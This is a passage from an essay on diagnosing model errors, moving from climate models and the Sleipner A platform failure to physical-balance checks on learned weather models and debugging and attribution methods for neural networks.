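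These errors don't show in the total, but a modeller can find them by also comparing the model with measurements taken under clear skies, where the ground's error appears by itself. Subtracting the clear-sky figure from the total gives the modelled effect of the clouds, which is 2 watts too strong.

O'Loughlin describes how Gleckler and colleagues used this kind of subtraction on 15 climate models in 1995. They had calculated how much heat the oceans would have to carry in each model. In some models, the heat flowed north across much of the southern hemisphere, when it should have flowed towards the South Pole. They suspected the clouds, because earlier work had found that cloud effects differed between models. When they replaced the models' cloud effects with measured ones, the heat flowed the right way. This traced the fault to the treatment of clouds, but not to a specific line of code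 in any model.

More recently, modellers at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research ran their model nearly 300 times to find out why its surface temperatures went wrong with new emissions data, and traced the problem mainly to the cloud components. *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes another case, in which the climate model CESM2 was too sensitive to greenhouse gases and became unstable when researchers simulated the last ice age. Restoring an older sub-model for the microscopic particles in clouds fixed the problem, and the researchers found that the newer one had the wrong particle concentrations.

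That swap was possible because both versions of the sub-model use the same named quantities, such as temperature and moisture, as inputs and outputs. Swapping a layer between two separately trained networks would usually produce meaningless output, because the next layer's inputs would be ordered or mixed differently from those it was trained on.

So modellers can locate some errors, though they may not be able to determine exactly how much each part of the model contributed. Lenhard and Winsberg could answer that the cloud sub-model caused the error only in combination with the rest of the model. O'Loughlin objects that this answer would rule out every diagnosis, whatever the evidence. He also points out that their examples come from projects comparing many models at once. One such project involved 31 teams, the models differed in many ways, and knowledge of each model was largely confined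 to the team that built it. These conditions alone could explain why some errors went undiagnosed.

The difficulty remains for a single model. Lenhard (2018) argues in *Holism or the Erosion of Modularity* that tuning and kludging erode the separation between parts in complex simulations generally, and that both are to some extent inevitable. Knowing which part to change may be enough to repair a model, but someone relying on it to simulate a much warmer climate also needs to know whether it matches today's climate because its errors cancel.

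### The Sleipner A platform

Named quantities help catch errors only if someone checks them. On 23 August 1991, workers in a Norwegian fjord were lowering the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform to prepare for attaching its deck. About 5 m short of the planned depth, a wall failed and water rushed in. The base sank within 18 minutes and broke up. No one was injured, but the total loss was about $700 million.

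*Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) describes the platform's base, which was 110 m high and had 24 hollow cells, with small triangular gaps called tricells where the inner walls met. The tricells were open at the top, so they filled with water and their walls had to withstand high pressure.

Engineers had calculated the forces with a finite-element model of 23,000 elements. *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) reports the findings of Statoil, the platform's operator. In the area that failed, the calculated shear forces, which tend to slide one part of a wall past the next, were only 53% of the correct values. The method for calculating the wall's strength also overestimated how much compression along the wall would help it resist shear.

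Collins and colleagues express the pressures as a depth of water:

| | Depth of water (m) |
|---|---|
| Failure predicted by the design rules | 120 |
| Strength required, with a safety factor of 1.5 | 105 |
| Pressure the wall had to resist safely | 70 |
| Estimated pressure at the actual failure | 65 |
| Failure predicted by a later analysis | 62 |

Collins and Vecchio's team at the University of Toronto did the later analysis, using a more realistic model of how reinforced concrete behaves. They knew that the wall had failed, so it was not a blind prediction, but their first run gave 62 m. They also found that making certain steel bars about half a metre longer would have let the wall withstand roughly another 20 m of water. That would have been enough for the operation, but not for the required safety margin.

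An engineer could have found the shear force by hand. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a re-analysis published by the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, simplifies the wall to a beam with water pressing on 5 m of its length. By symmetry, each end carries half the load, so for a strip of wall 1 m high, the shear at each end is 2.5 times the pressure. At a depth of 65 m, the water pressure is about 640 kN per square metre, which gives a shear of about 1,600 kN. The computer's figure, at 53% of the correct value, would have been about 850 kN.

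The elements of the original model were large and distorted. When NAFEMS used a similar mesh, the shear calculated from the stresses inside an element was 48% wrong at that point, and 62% wrong if an engineer took it as the value at the end of the wall. But adding up the forces at the corners of the elements gives the correct shear on any mesh. A finite-element model can therefore contain both a correct and an incorrect value for the same force, and comparing them would expose the problem. Hand calculation is less exact for some other quantities, such as the bending moment, where the estimate was about 14% too high because it treated the ends of the wall as rigid.

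The engineers missed the error partly because they relied on the same faulty software to choose what to check. It examined several thousand locations under several hundred sets of loads and picked out the critical ones, which people could then check by hand. It didn't pick out the ends of the tricell walls because it underestimated the force there and overestimated their strength. Statoil's investigators found that the engineers had made few independent evaluations of the results, and Collins and colleagues note that expensive, formal quality-assurance procedures also missed the errors.

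The named quantities were useful after the accident. Within about two months, Statoil had considered 24 other possible causes and identified the wrong shear forces, along with poor detailing of the steel and the lack of a separate design for the joint. It concluded that even correct forces would not have led to a sound design. The builder's inquiry reached the same main conclusion. Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that full-scale trials on eight test sections confirmed the causes. Meanwhile, engineers designed the replacement by hand and had built most of it before the new computer results arrived.

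If a neural network had chosen the wall's reinforcement directly from the platform's dimensions, investigators could still have calculated the shear by hand and found that the wall was too weak. But they would have had no shear figure from the network to compare with theirs, so they couldn't have told whether it had underestimated the force, overestimated the wall's strength or gone wrong in some other way. At Sleipner, they could separate the errors in force and strength and correct each one.

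### Three kinds of transparency

Creel divides transparency into three kinds, which help show where simulations and networks differ. Functional transparency is knowing the rule a program uses to turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that rule. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, including the data and hardware used.

| | Large simulation | Trained network |
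|---|---|---|
| Functional | Main equations known, but kludges can alter the overall rule | Training rule known, learned rule mostly unknown |
| Structural | Often poor, because the code is large and its parts interact | Each node is simple, but a map of the nodes does not explain the result |
| Run | Good if someone records the data, settings and hardware | Good on the same condition |

Networks are at no particular disadvantage in run transparency. In Creel's example of a hardware fault, cosmic rays can corrupt a balloon-borne telescope's stored data. Studying the code would not reveal the corruption, whether the program were a simulation or a network.

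Simulations can also have poor structural transparency. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project to map the universe, compared two standard cosmology programs and found coding errors that their field had not known about. The comparison could reveal errors because both programs were supposed to calculate the same physical quantity. A mismatch between the activations of two trained networks would not indicate an error.

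The largest difference is therefore in functional transparency. An engineer who knows that a program balances forces also knows which of its numbers are forces and what they should add up to. Creel says we may be able to trace every neuron's response to an image and still not know how the network's learned rule classifies it.

### When a readable model is wrong

Any engineer could read the rules for shear strength used at Sleipner, but they predicted failure at 120 m instead of 65 m. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the problem, because the rules did not match the behaviour of real concrete. In simulation terms, the finite-element error was a failure of verification and the strength error was a failure of validation.

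Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model is "link uncertainty" rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it represents. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, is simple enough to run with coins on a checkerboard. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type, and eventually the coins separate into clusters. This shows how people's preferences about their neighbours could segregate a city, but not that they actually do. Researchers found some limited evidence of that only years later.

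Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs, and its link to the world is strong because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. Another, Deep Patient, predicts 78 medical conditions from patients' records. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which its developers attributed to routine screening. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests. A third network, given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, could tell which was which 91% of the time. Its developers saw this as support for a theory about prenatal hormones. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, so Sullivan finds the link very weak.

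This is persuasive about what scientists can learn from a model, but opacity makes the link harder to test. Anyone can read Schelling's assumption about neighbours and then ask real people about their preferences, but Deep Patient's developers had to guess from its failures what it was relying on. A good record may still justify trusting a model, as Beisbart (2026) suggests in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* for AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, but the record alone doesn't show where an error entered.

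### A difference of degree or kind

Individual numbers in the two types of model differ in kind. An engineer can use statics to calculate what the shear in a tricell wall should be, but an activation has no expected value unless someone designs the network to provide one or discovers what the activation represents.

Whole models differ in degree, because many contain both measurable and unmeasurable quantities. A climate model calculates temperatures that anyone can compare with thermometer readings, but it may also contain an ad hoc adjustment whose value nobody can measure. People also choose a neural network's overall design and may know exactly what a particular part is for.

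O'Loughlin and colleagues describe a machine-learning weather model that became unstable in forecasts longer than about ten days. Its developers suspected a component that represented the weather as a sum of sine and cosine waves, which suit a flat map whose edges join up but cause trouble at the poles of a globe. Researchers replaced these waves with ones designed for a sphere, and the model stayed stable for up to a year. They could find this fault by reasoning about geometry because people had chosen the waves, but the same reasoning would not have helped them find a faulty learned weight.

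## Checking a model's outputs against physical laws

Some checks on a learned model need no access to its internals. If the model outputs several quantities that a physical law ties together, an engineer can test them against one another. Suppose a network predicts the beam's peak bending moment, M, as well as its sag. For an evenly loaded beam, the earlier formulas for moment and deflection combine into

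sag = 5ML²/48EI,

so a moment of 45 kNm requires a sag of 28 mm. If the network returns 45 kNm and 20 mm, at least one of the figures is wrong, and the engineer can know this without measuring a real beam.

Weather models suit this kind of check because they output wind, temperature, humidity and the heights of pressure levels across the globe. Meteorologists have tried it on more than a dozen learned models. Some found forecasts that broke basic physical balances within hours, while others found forecasts that followed them slightly more closely than the real atmosphere does.

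### Two balances in the atmosphere

Air pressure falls with height, so the air below any layer pushes up harder than the air above pushes down. In hydrostatic balance, the difference equals the layer's weight. Warm air takes up more room than cold air of the same weight, so the distance between two pressure levels depends on the temperature of the air between them.

Two common levels are 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, and 500 hPa, about 5.5 km up. Models usually give their heights as geopotential, Φ, the energy needed to lift a kilogram of air there from sea level. Dividing Φ by 9.81 m/s², the acceleration due to gravity, turns it into metres. For these two levels, hydrostatic balance requires

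Φ₅₀₀ − Φ₈₅₀ = R × Tᵥ × ln(850/500),

where R is the gas constant of dry air, 287 J per kilogram per kelvin, and Tᵥ is the layer's mean virtual temperature, which is the ordinary temperature with a small addition for moisture.

If Tᵥ is 270 K, the right-hand side is about 41,120 m²/s², which makes the layer 4,192 m thick. Suppose the model's geopotentials differ by only 40,900 m²/s². The residual is then about 220 m²/s², or 22 m of height, so the model's temperature and geopotentials imply different thicknesses for the same layer. Either cooling the layer by 1.4 K or raising the upper level by 22 m would remove the discrepancy, so we can't tell from the residual whether the temperature or the height is wrong.

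Geostrophic balance links height to wind. Pressure differences push air towards low pressure, but the Earth's rotation deflects moving air sideways, an effect that meteorologists treat as a force, the Coriolis force. When the two cancel, the air flows along the lines of equal height on a pressure map, at a speed of

V = (1/f) × (change in Φ per metre of horizontal distance),

where f = 2Ω sin(latitude) and Ω is the Earth's rate of rotation. At 45° latitude f is about 0.000103 per second. If the 500 hPa level drops by 100 m over 500 km, the geostrophic wind is 19 m/s, and a forecaster can compare this with the wind that the model predicts at the same place.

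A forecast can depart from the formula and still be right, because the formula leaves out friction and acceleration. *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) describes it as a good approximation only for large weather systems outside the tropics. Winds around fronts and storms often depart from it. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) scored ten learned models on four such balances combined, with 1 as perfect balance. ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, scored about 0.55, so a forecast that scored far higher would also be suspicious. The checker therefore has to know how large a mismatch is normal, and can get this from past weather.

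### An early warning in very long forecasts

In *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the hydrostatic residual to check for problems in FourCastNet 3, a learned model from Nvidia. Like GraphCast, it forecasts in six-hour steps, each starting from the previous step's output. Developers tune such models for forecasts of up to about two weeks, but Wang and colleagues ran this one for up to two simulated years, from four starting dates in 2021 with five random seeds each. All 20 runs ended in numerical blow-up, 18 within the first year.

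At every step, the check calculated the residual for the 12 layers between the model's 13 pressure levels, at about a million grid points, and combined the residuals into one number, D, their root mean square. In ERA5 data for 2000 to 2015, D stayed between 83 and 145 m²/s². The threshold was set at 157 m²/s², equivalent to 16 m of height. A single residual of 220 m²/s², as in the worked example, would hardly change D.

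In all 20 runs, D crossed the threshold at least 58 days before the blow-up, with a median of about 66 days. The usual global averages still looked normal at that point. The median departure from ERA5 was 0.11 K at 100 hPa, about 16 km up, and 0.06 K near the ground. D also crossed a lower threshold of 145 and a higher one of 164 before every failure, by a median of 94 and 64 days respectively.

The useful warning is shorter than 66 days because a run's output stops making sense before the run ends. The error in global average near-surface temperature exceeded 10 K a median of 29 days after D crossed the threshold. In half of the runs, D dropped back below the threshold for a while, and the longest warning, 293 days, came from one of these temporary crossings.

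Every uncorrected run failed, so these runs can't show how often the warning would appear in a healthy run. Single runs of other models suggest that both false alarms and missed failures happen. In Aurora, D rose above the threshold and stayed there, but the model remained stable for two years. Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, went wrong without triggering the warning. Its atmosphere cooled from top to bottom and lost most of its seasonal variation in the Arctic, but the heights fell along with the temperatures, so the residual stayed normal.

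### How far the warning locates the fault

To test whether the imbalance helped cause the failures, Wang and colleagues repeated the runs with a three-part correction that switched on when D first crossed the threshold. The first part kept the predicted temperature and humidity and moved the upper pressure levels up to a tenth of the way towards balance at each step, aiming for ERA5's normal residual instead of zero. The second limited extreme winds at 50 hPa over the tropics, and the third limited abnormal temperatures near the ground. The researchers then removed parts of the correction to see which ones mattered.

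| Correction applied to the 2021 runs | Runs that lasted two years, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| All three parts | 20 |
| No hydrostatic part | 0 |
| No wind limit | 8 |
| No surface temperature limit | 20 |
| Hydrostatic part only | 9 |

Another 20 runs from 2023 gave the same result, so all 40 corrected runs lasted two years and all 40 uncorrected controls failed. Each corrected run was identical to its control until the correction began, so this is strong evidence that the correction prevented the failure. But the imbalance was not the whole problem, because the only eight runs that survived without the wind limit were ones in which it would never have switched on.

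In every run, the largest imbalance in the ten days before the crossing was in the tropics between 50 and 100 hPa, roughly 16 to 20 km up. By the crossing, the average discrepancy there was equivalent to 3.9 K, compared with 1.6 K in ERA5. When the network received corrected inputs, the imbalance in its own predictions, measured before the next correction, returned to normal levels. The imbalance therefore seems to build up mainly because the model keeps taking its own unbalanced output as input.

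These checks do not identify a faulty weight, a component of the network or a bad training example. FourCastNet 3 has no separate terms for sunlight or condensation, so a modeller cannot trace the wrong temperature to one of them, as they could in a physics-based model. Wang and colleagues do not explain what caused the imbalance or the excessively strong tropical jet that preceded the cooling at 100 hPa in 11 of the 20 uncorrected runs.

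They also tried adapted versions of the correction on five other models, with one run each. It helped GraphCast, GenCast, Aurora and AIFS to varying degrees but made FuXi drift from ERA5 sooner. Repairing one balance was not enough for FuXi because it was also losing geostrophic balance, and its surface conditions and mass were drifting.

### A storm forecast with good scores and poor balance

FourCastNet 3's forecasts became unbalanced after weeks. In *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026) found a different kind of imbalance after only six hours in forecasts from Bris, a learned model from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute with grid points 2.5 km apart over northern Europe. They studied Poly, a severe windstorm that hit the Netherlands on 5 July 2023, and compared Bris's forecasts with those of MEPS,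 a physics-based model on an equally fine grid, and with the analysis, the best estimate of the actual weather.

Bris did well when judged by average error. Its wind speeds were closer to the analysis than those of MEPS, both near the ground and at 500 hPa, although MEPS was generally better for pressure. In a six-hour forecast, Bris placed the storm's centre 17 km from its position in the analysis, and MEPS placed it 14 km away.

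Hydrostatic balance also held on average, with about the same mean departure between 500 and 400 hPa in Bris, MEPS and the analysis. Pasquini and colleagues checked geostrophic balance only where the wind was steady enough for it to hold approximately. Even there, the winds in Bris departed from it much more than those in MEPS or the analysis, and the gap widened as the forecast went further ahead.

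Bris also broke the continuity equation, which expresses the fact that air can't vanish or pile up without limit. If the wind spreads out horizontally within a layer, air has to come in from above or below:

∂ω/∂p = −∇·v.

Here p is pressure, ω is the vertical motion measured as a rate of change of pressure, and ∇·v is the rate at which the horizontal wind v spreads out. In MEPS and the analysis, maps of the two sides showed the expected pattern. In Bris, the two sides agreed loosely across the storm as a whole, but at small scales the horizontal term, ∇·v, was mostly noise.

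Such noise can ruin the geostrophic balance while barely affecting the average error. Suppose the height of the 500 hPa level is wrong by 1 m at one grid point and correct at the next, 2.5 km away. The error is tiny compared with the level's height of 5.5 km, but the geostrophic formula uses the slope between the two points. At 45° latitude, a false drop of 1 m over 2.5 km adds a false wind of 38 m/s. On the 28 km grid of a typical global model, the same error adds only 3.4 m/s. The error hardly affects the hydrostatic check, which compares levels one above the other, because 1 m is small relative to a layer more than a kilometre thick.

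Pasquini and colleagues tested this explanation directly by replacing each value with the average over a square of 13 by 13 grid points, about 32 km across. The noise disappeared and Bris came much closer to balance. They don't know where the noise comes from. It was worse higher up, which may be because the developers gave the upper levels less weight in training. Another possible reason is that Bris was trained on 43 years of coarse data but only 3.3 years of fine data.

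Pasquini and colleagues couldn't test Bris against the full law of motion, in which any imbalance between the forces causes an acceleration. Bris produces a map every six hours, and a storm changes too much in that time to calculate the wind's acceleration from one map to the next. They could test only relations that assume the forces nearly cancel, and only those for which Bris outputs the necessary variables. A physics-based model advances in much shorter steps, so its users can save the missing information.

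This result comes from one storm and one version of the model. A newer version, trained with a loss that also compares patterns at different scales, produces better fine structure.

### Why other forecasts looked well balanced

The first studies reached opposite conclusions about Pangu-Weather. Bonavita found that its winds weakened as the forecast went on. The ageostrophic part (the difference between the actual and geostrophic wind) shrank most, so the forecast was closer to geostrophic balance than ERA5. ECMWF's physics-based model stayed close to ERA5 throughout. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) ran four classic experiments unlike anything in the training data and concluded that the model had learned realistic physics. For instance, when they added steady heating in the tropics, the surrounding winds responded as theory predicts,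 and large waves spread towards the poles.

These findings are compatible, because a model can get the large-scale response right and still lose fine detail. Ageostrophic winds, the unbalanced part of the flow, are concentrated at small scales, so blurring a map removes much of them and makes it look more balanced. Bonavita estimated that Pangu-Weather resolved features only down to 500–700 km, despite its 28 km grid. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* reports that GraphCast and Aurora were slightly too balanced at most heights compared with full-resolution ERA5, and ArchesWeather much more so. Most of the difference disappeared in a fairer comparison, with ERA5 smoothed to match the forecasts.

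Bris had both faults, with winds that varied too little over distances of 30–300 km and too much below 20 km. Researchers can therefore find too much balance or too little, depending on the scale they examine.

The imbalance also depends on the model. Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, checked forecasts started on every day of 2020. For each model, they calculated the typical size of the imbalance and subtracted the figure for ERA5, so zero means the forecasts are as balanced as ERA5 and a negative number means they are more balanced.

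| Model | Geostrophic, 12 hours ahead (m/s) | Geostrophic, 10 days ahead (m/s) | Hydrostatic, 10 days ahead (m²/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physics-based model | 0.29 | 0.17 | −1.67 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.95 | 1.76 | −12.26 |
| GraphCast | −0.25 | 2.08 | −19.45 |
| FuXi | 4.90 | 28.79 | −33.63 |

By day ten, FuXi's winds were badly inconsistent with its pressure field, while its heights and temperatures were more consistent with each other than those in ERA5. Kasteleyn and colleagues interpret the negative hydrostatic figures as a sign of smoothing. They had to calculate FuXi's hydrostatic figures without humidity, which was missing from the archive.

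Garg and colleagues checked hydrostatic balance only between 850 and 500 hPa, and only for the first ten days. The check could not have found the imbalance in FourCastNet 3, which began far above that layer and had its earliest crossing on day 37. In their study, the models had similar hydrostatic balance scores, about 0.89 to 0.90. But by day 15 the combined scores of Atlas, FuXi and FengWu had fallen to 0.40, 0.34 and 0.46, all below ERA5's 0.55.

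Training can affect how physically realistic a network's forecasts are, even when its design stays the same. Fan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning More Physically Realistic Dynamics in Machine-Learning Based Weather Forecasting*, trained two copies of one network. They trained the first with the ordinary loss, which scores each variable separately. For the second, they compressed the forecast and the true weather with a separate network that had learned how the variables vary together, then scored the difference between the compressed versions. Over 30 days, the second copy's geostrophic imbalance stayed about 1.7% below that of ERA5. The first copy drifted, and after day 15 its pressure field implied persistent easterly winds in the middle latitudes, which Fan and colleagues call physically implausible.

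*FastNet* (2025) reports a similar improvement in another model, with grid points about 100 km apart. Maps of the geostrophic wind in Storm Ciarán, which hit north-western Europe in November 2023, showed a honeycomb pattern with no physical cause. Adding the slopes of the predicted fields to the loss smoothed the pattern. The geostrophic check gave the developers a specific fault to fix but did not identify which weights caused it.

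### A balanced forecast can still be wrong

Yesterday's weather map would pass every one of these checks if it were submitted as next week's forecast, because it describes real air and is just as balanced. Balance is a relation between quantities, so errors that change all of them together leave it intact, as Pangu-Weather's gradual cooling did.

Storm Poly gives a more practical example. Air near the storm's centre moves in a tight circle, so the balance must include centrifugal force. Pasquini and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the pressure field to remove the noise, then tested the balance on that curve. In a 30-hour forecast, the winds in Bris mostly stayed within 5 m/s of this balance, while those in MEPS and the analysis departed from it by up to 15 m/s. Yet Bris underestimated the strongest winds, south of the centre, by at least 10 m/s. It had predicted a weaker storm, in which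 weaker winds were consistent with a gentler pressure slope.

Better balance doesn't guarantee lower error either. At long range, the unbalanced copy in Fan and colleagues' experiment had the smaller average error for every variable, partly because blurring a forecast avoids large misses. Forecasts with similar errors can also differ in physical structure. In *ExtremePhysBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two forecasts of the tropical cyclone Meari whose errors differed by no more than 10% on any of 15 measures. The forecasts were 9.5 points apart on a 100-point score for physical structure, which covers features such as the storm's rotation and its warm core. But the score depends on a comparison with ERA5, so nobody could calculate it until after the storm.

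Conservation laws offer another check, but only if a model outputs the relevant quantities. The total mass of dry air in the atmosphere should not change over ten days. Kasteleyn and colleagues found that GraphCast lost about 0.003% of it per day, roughly ten times the drift in ECMWF's physics-based model. The total mass of water is harder to judge because evaporation adds to it and rain removes it. Not all the models output both evaporation and rain, so the researchers could only compare each model's trend in total water with the trend in ERA5. Relative to ERA5, GraphCast gained about 0.18% a day and Pangu-Weather lost 0.27%, but the physics-based model also lost 0.10%.

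Checking a model's outputs against a physical law does not test the model if the developers built that law into its architecture, because the model will satisfy the law whatever else it gets wrong. Many learned models also produce outputs that cannot be checked against any physical law. The SAFARI-1 network outputs a detector reading and its uncertainty, and reactor physics provides no way to calculate one from the other. A network that identifies skin cancer from a photograph may return only a probability. A doctor can compare that probability with a biopsy result, but there is no equation for calculating what it should have been.

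## Working backwards from a wrong prediction

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to detect arthritis in knee X-rays, and the network gives a 90% probability of arthritis for a knee that a specialist finds healthy. The network has no other outputs to compare with that figure, and the modeller investigating the error has no failed step to inspect. But the modeller can look for a fault in how people built the network, or ask which parts of the X-ray or which training examples the prediction depended on.

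### Where the fault could be

| Fault | How it could cause the wrong prediction | A check that might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Most arthritic knees in the training set came from one hospital, whose tag also appears on this X-ray | Cover the tag and run the network again |
| Labels | Someone recorded healthy training knees as arthritic | Have a specialist reread a sample |
| Code | The program scales brightness differently in training and in use | Display the exact numbers that enter the network |
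| Optimisation | Training stopped too early or changed the parameters too much at each step | Train for longer or with smaller steps |
| Model choice | The network shrinks the image until the gap between the bones disappears | Train a network that takes finer images |
| Evaluation | The program compared the prediction with another patient's diagnosis | Match a few predictions to patients by hand |

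The typing error in the beam model was easier to diagnose because it left some quantities right and others wrong. In the machine-learning model, any of the faults can produce the same wrong probability, perhaps with slightly lower overall accuracy.

Training can also hide faults, because it adjusts the parameters to whatever the program actually does. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2019) gives two examples. In the first, a developer adds mirrored copies of images to the training data, a common practice, but forgets to swap labels that depend on left and right. The network may still work fairly well, because it can learn to recognise the mirrored images and reverse its answers for them. In the second, a developer means to limit the size of the gradients, which determine the parameter updates, but limits the loss by mistake. The network then learns nothing from the most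 unusual training examples. A modeller who sees it fail on rare cases could easily conclude that it needs more data.

In *Why is machine learning 'hard'?*, Enam describes a training loss that fell but kept jumping back up at regular intervals. The program had failed to shuffle the examples properly, though the symptom looked like a problem with the data. Enam argues that ordinary software can go wrong in its algorithm or its implementation, while machine learning can also go wrong in its data or its model. If each can go wrong in ten ways, there are 10,000 combinations instead of 100. This overstates the difficulty when there is only one fault, because the modeller then has 40 possible causes to check instead of 20. But several faults can be present at once, and testing a fix often takes hours or days of retraining.

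The evaluation may be at fault too. Reiter (2025), in *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, reports that a project to reproduce experiments from five papers found bugs, reporting errors or similar problems in all five. In one case, two systems had identical scores, which led the researchers to look further and find a bug in how the outputs were prepared for scoring. Unexpectedly good results are also suspicious. When a student's simple model scored 100% on a difficult task, Reiter thought the test answers had probably leaked into the training data.

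Some systems are easier to diagnose because they consist of several models in a row. In *Building Machine Learning Systems is More Debugging Than Development*, Ng describes a system that sends a customer's email to the right department, looks up the product and drafts a reply. A person could do each step, so a developer can read each step's output and find where the system first went wrong. This is ordinary checking of intermediate results, but it only works between the models. If the error is inside the model that chose the department, the developer has the same problem as the modeller with the knee X-ray.

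### Training checks with known answers

Nobody knows what a network's activations should be, but some quantities in training, such as the loss before training begins, have expected values. A classifier's loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct class. An untrained classifier with ten classes should give each a probability of about 0.1, so its loss should start near −ln 0.1 = ln 10 = 2.30. If it starts at 6.91, which is ln 1,000, the network may still have an output layer designed for 1,000 classes. Karpathy recommends setting up a network that predicts a number, such as the sag of a beam, so that it initially predicts the average of the training measurements. Its mean squared error should then start near their variance.

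Another check is to train the network on a very small batch, even two examples. A sound network with enough parameters should fit them almost perfectly, with a loss close to zero. If it can't, Karpathy concludes that there is a bug. This is still standard advice, and *dropout overfit sanity check* (2026) recommends running the check before a full training run, or having an AI coding agent run it. It also warns against automatically turning off dropout, which randomly switches off nodes, just because the aim is to overfit. The check will not find wrong labels, because a network can fit two wrongly labelled knees as easily as two correctly labelled ones.

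To find out whether a network uses its inputs at all, a developer can set them all to zero and train it again. The version with real inputs should do better. A more exact check tests whether the code mixes information between examples. The developer calculates how much the output for one X-ray would change if each number in the batch changed slightly. The result should be exactly zero for every number in the other X-rays. Karpathy notes that a network with this bug will typically still train fairly well, because it learns to ignore the other examples.

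Shuffling the labels of the training examples should reduce a model's accuracy on the test set to chance. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels and reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on test images, which means about 10% for ten equally common classes. A much higher test score would suggest that the training set included test images with their true labels, or that the scoring program was wrong. High training accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything useful.

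These checks resemble the limiting cases that engineers use, because the developer knows the answer in advance. But they test the training procedure as a whole, so the knee network could pass all of them and still rely on the hospital's tag.

### Dividing the credit among inputs

To find out which parts of the X-ray mattered, the modeller can use attribution, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. For an image, the result is usually a heat map, or saliency map, with a score for every pixel.

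The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xⱼ, which measures how fast the output f changes when input xⱼ changes slightly. A gradient can be close to zero even for an important input, if the output has already levelled off. Partly for this reason, some methods multiply the gradient by the input:

credit for xⱼ = xⱼ × ∂f/∂xⱼ.

Integrated gradients go further and compare the input with a baseline, b, which represents the absence of information. For images the baseline is often solid black. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and averages the gradient along the way:

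credit for xⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(b + α(x − b)) dα.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Start with every input at its baseline value and switch them to their actual values one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the output when it switches, averaged over every possible order:

credit for xⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)!/p!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)].

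Here p is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every group S of inputs other than j. The value v(S) is the output with only the inputs in S switched on, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S are switched on before j. Thirty inputs form more than a billion groups, so software has to estimate the sum. The best-known version, SHAP, usually averages over many baselines drawn from the training data.

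Crediting each input with its value times its gradient can produce credits that don't add up to the model's output. For example, a beam that carries x₁ = 2 kN per metre over a length of x₂ = 3 m has a total load of f = x₁x₂ = 6 kN. The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, or 3, and the gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁, or 2. The credits are therefore 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6, which add up to 12, twice the output.

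For integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0), the gradient with respect to x₁ equals x₂, which rises steadily from 0 to 3 along the path and averages 1.5. Multiplying this average by the change in x₁, which is 2, gives x₁ an attribution of 3. The same calculation for x₂ also gives 3. With a baseline of (1, 1), x₂ rises from 1 to 3 and averages 2, while x₁ changes by 1, so the attribution for x₁ is 2. The attribution for x₂ is still 3, because x₁ averages 1.5 and x₂ changes by 2.

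| Method | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley values from (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values happen to agree for this function. Their credits always add up to the output minus the output at the baseline, which is 6 − 0 or 6 − 1 here. A modeller can use this total to check that the software calculated the credits correctly, much as an engineer checks that the reactions add up to the load. An engineer can also confirm that the load is 6 kN, but no similar check exists for the split, because there is no correct answer to how much of the load comes from the load per metre and how much from the length.

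The choice of baseline also matters in practice. With a black baseline, integrated gradients give no credit to black pixels, because xⱼ − bⱼ is zero for them. A narrowed gap between the bones is a sign of arthritis, but the gap is dark on an X-ray, so it would get little credit even if the network depended on it.

### What a score says about the model

A modeller usually wants to know how the output would change if an input were different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a large class of attribution methods can't reliably answer this question. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the credits assigned to the inputs add up to the output minus the baseline output (or its average over several baselines). Linear means that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's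 credit depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

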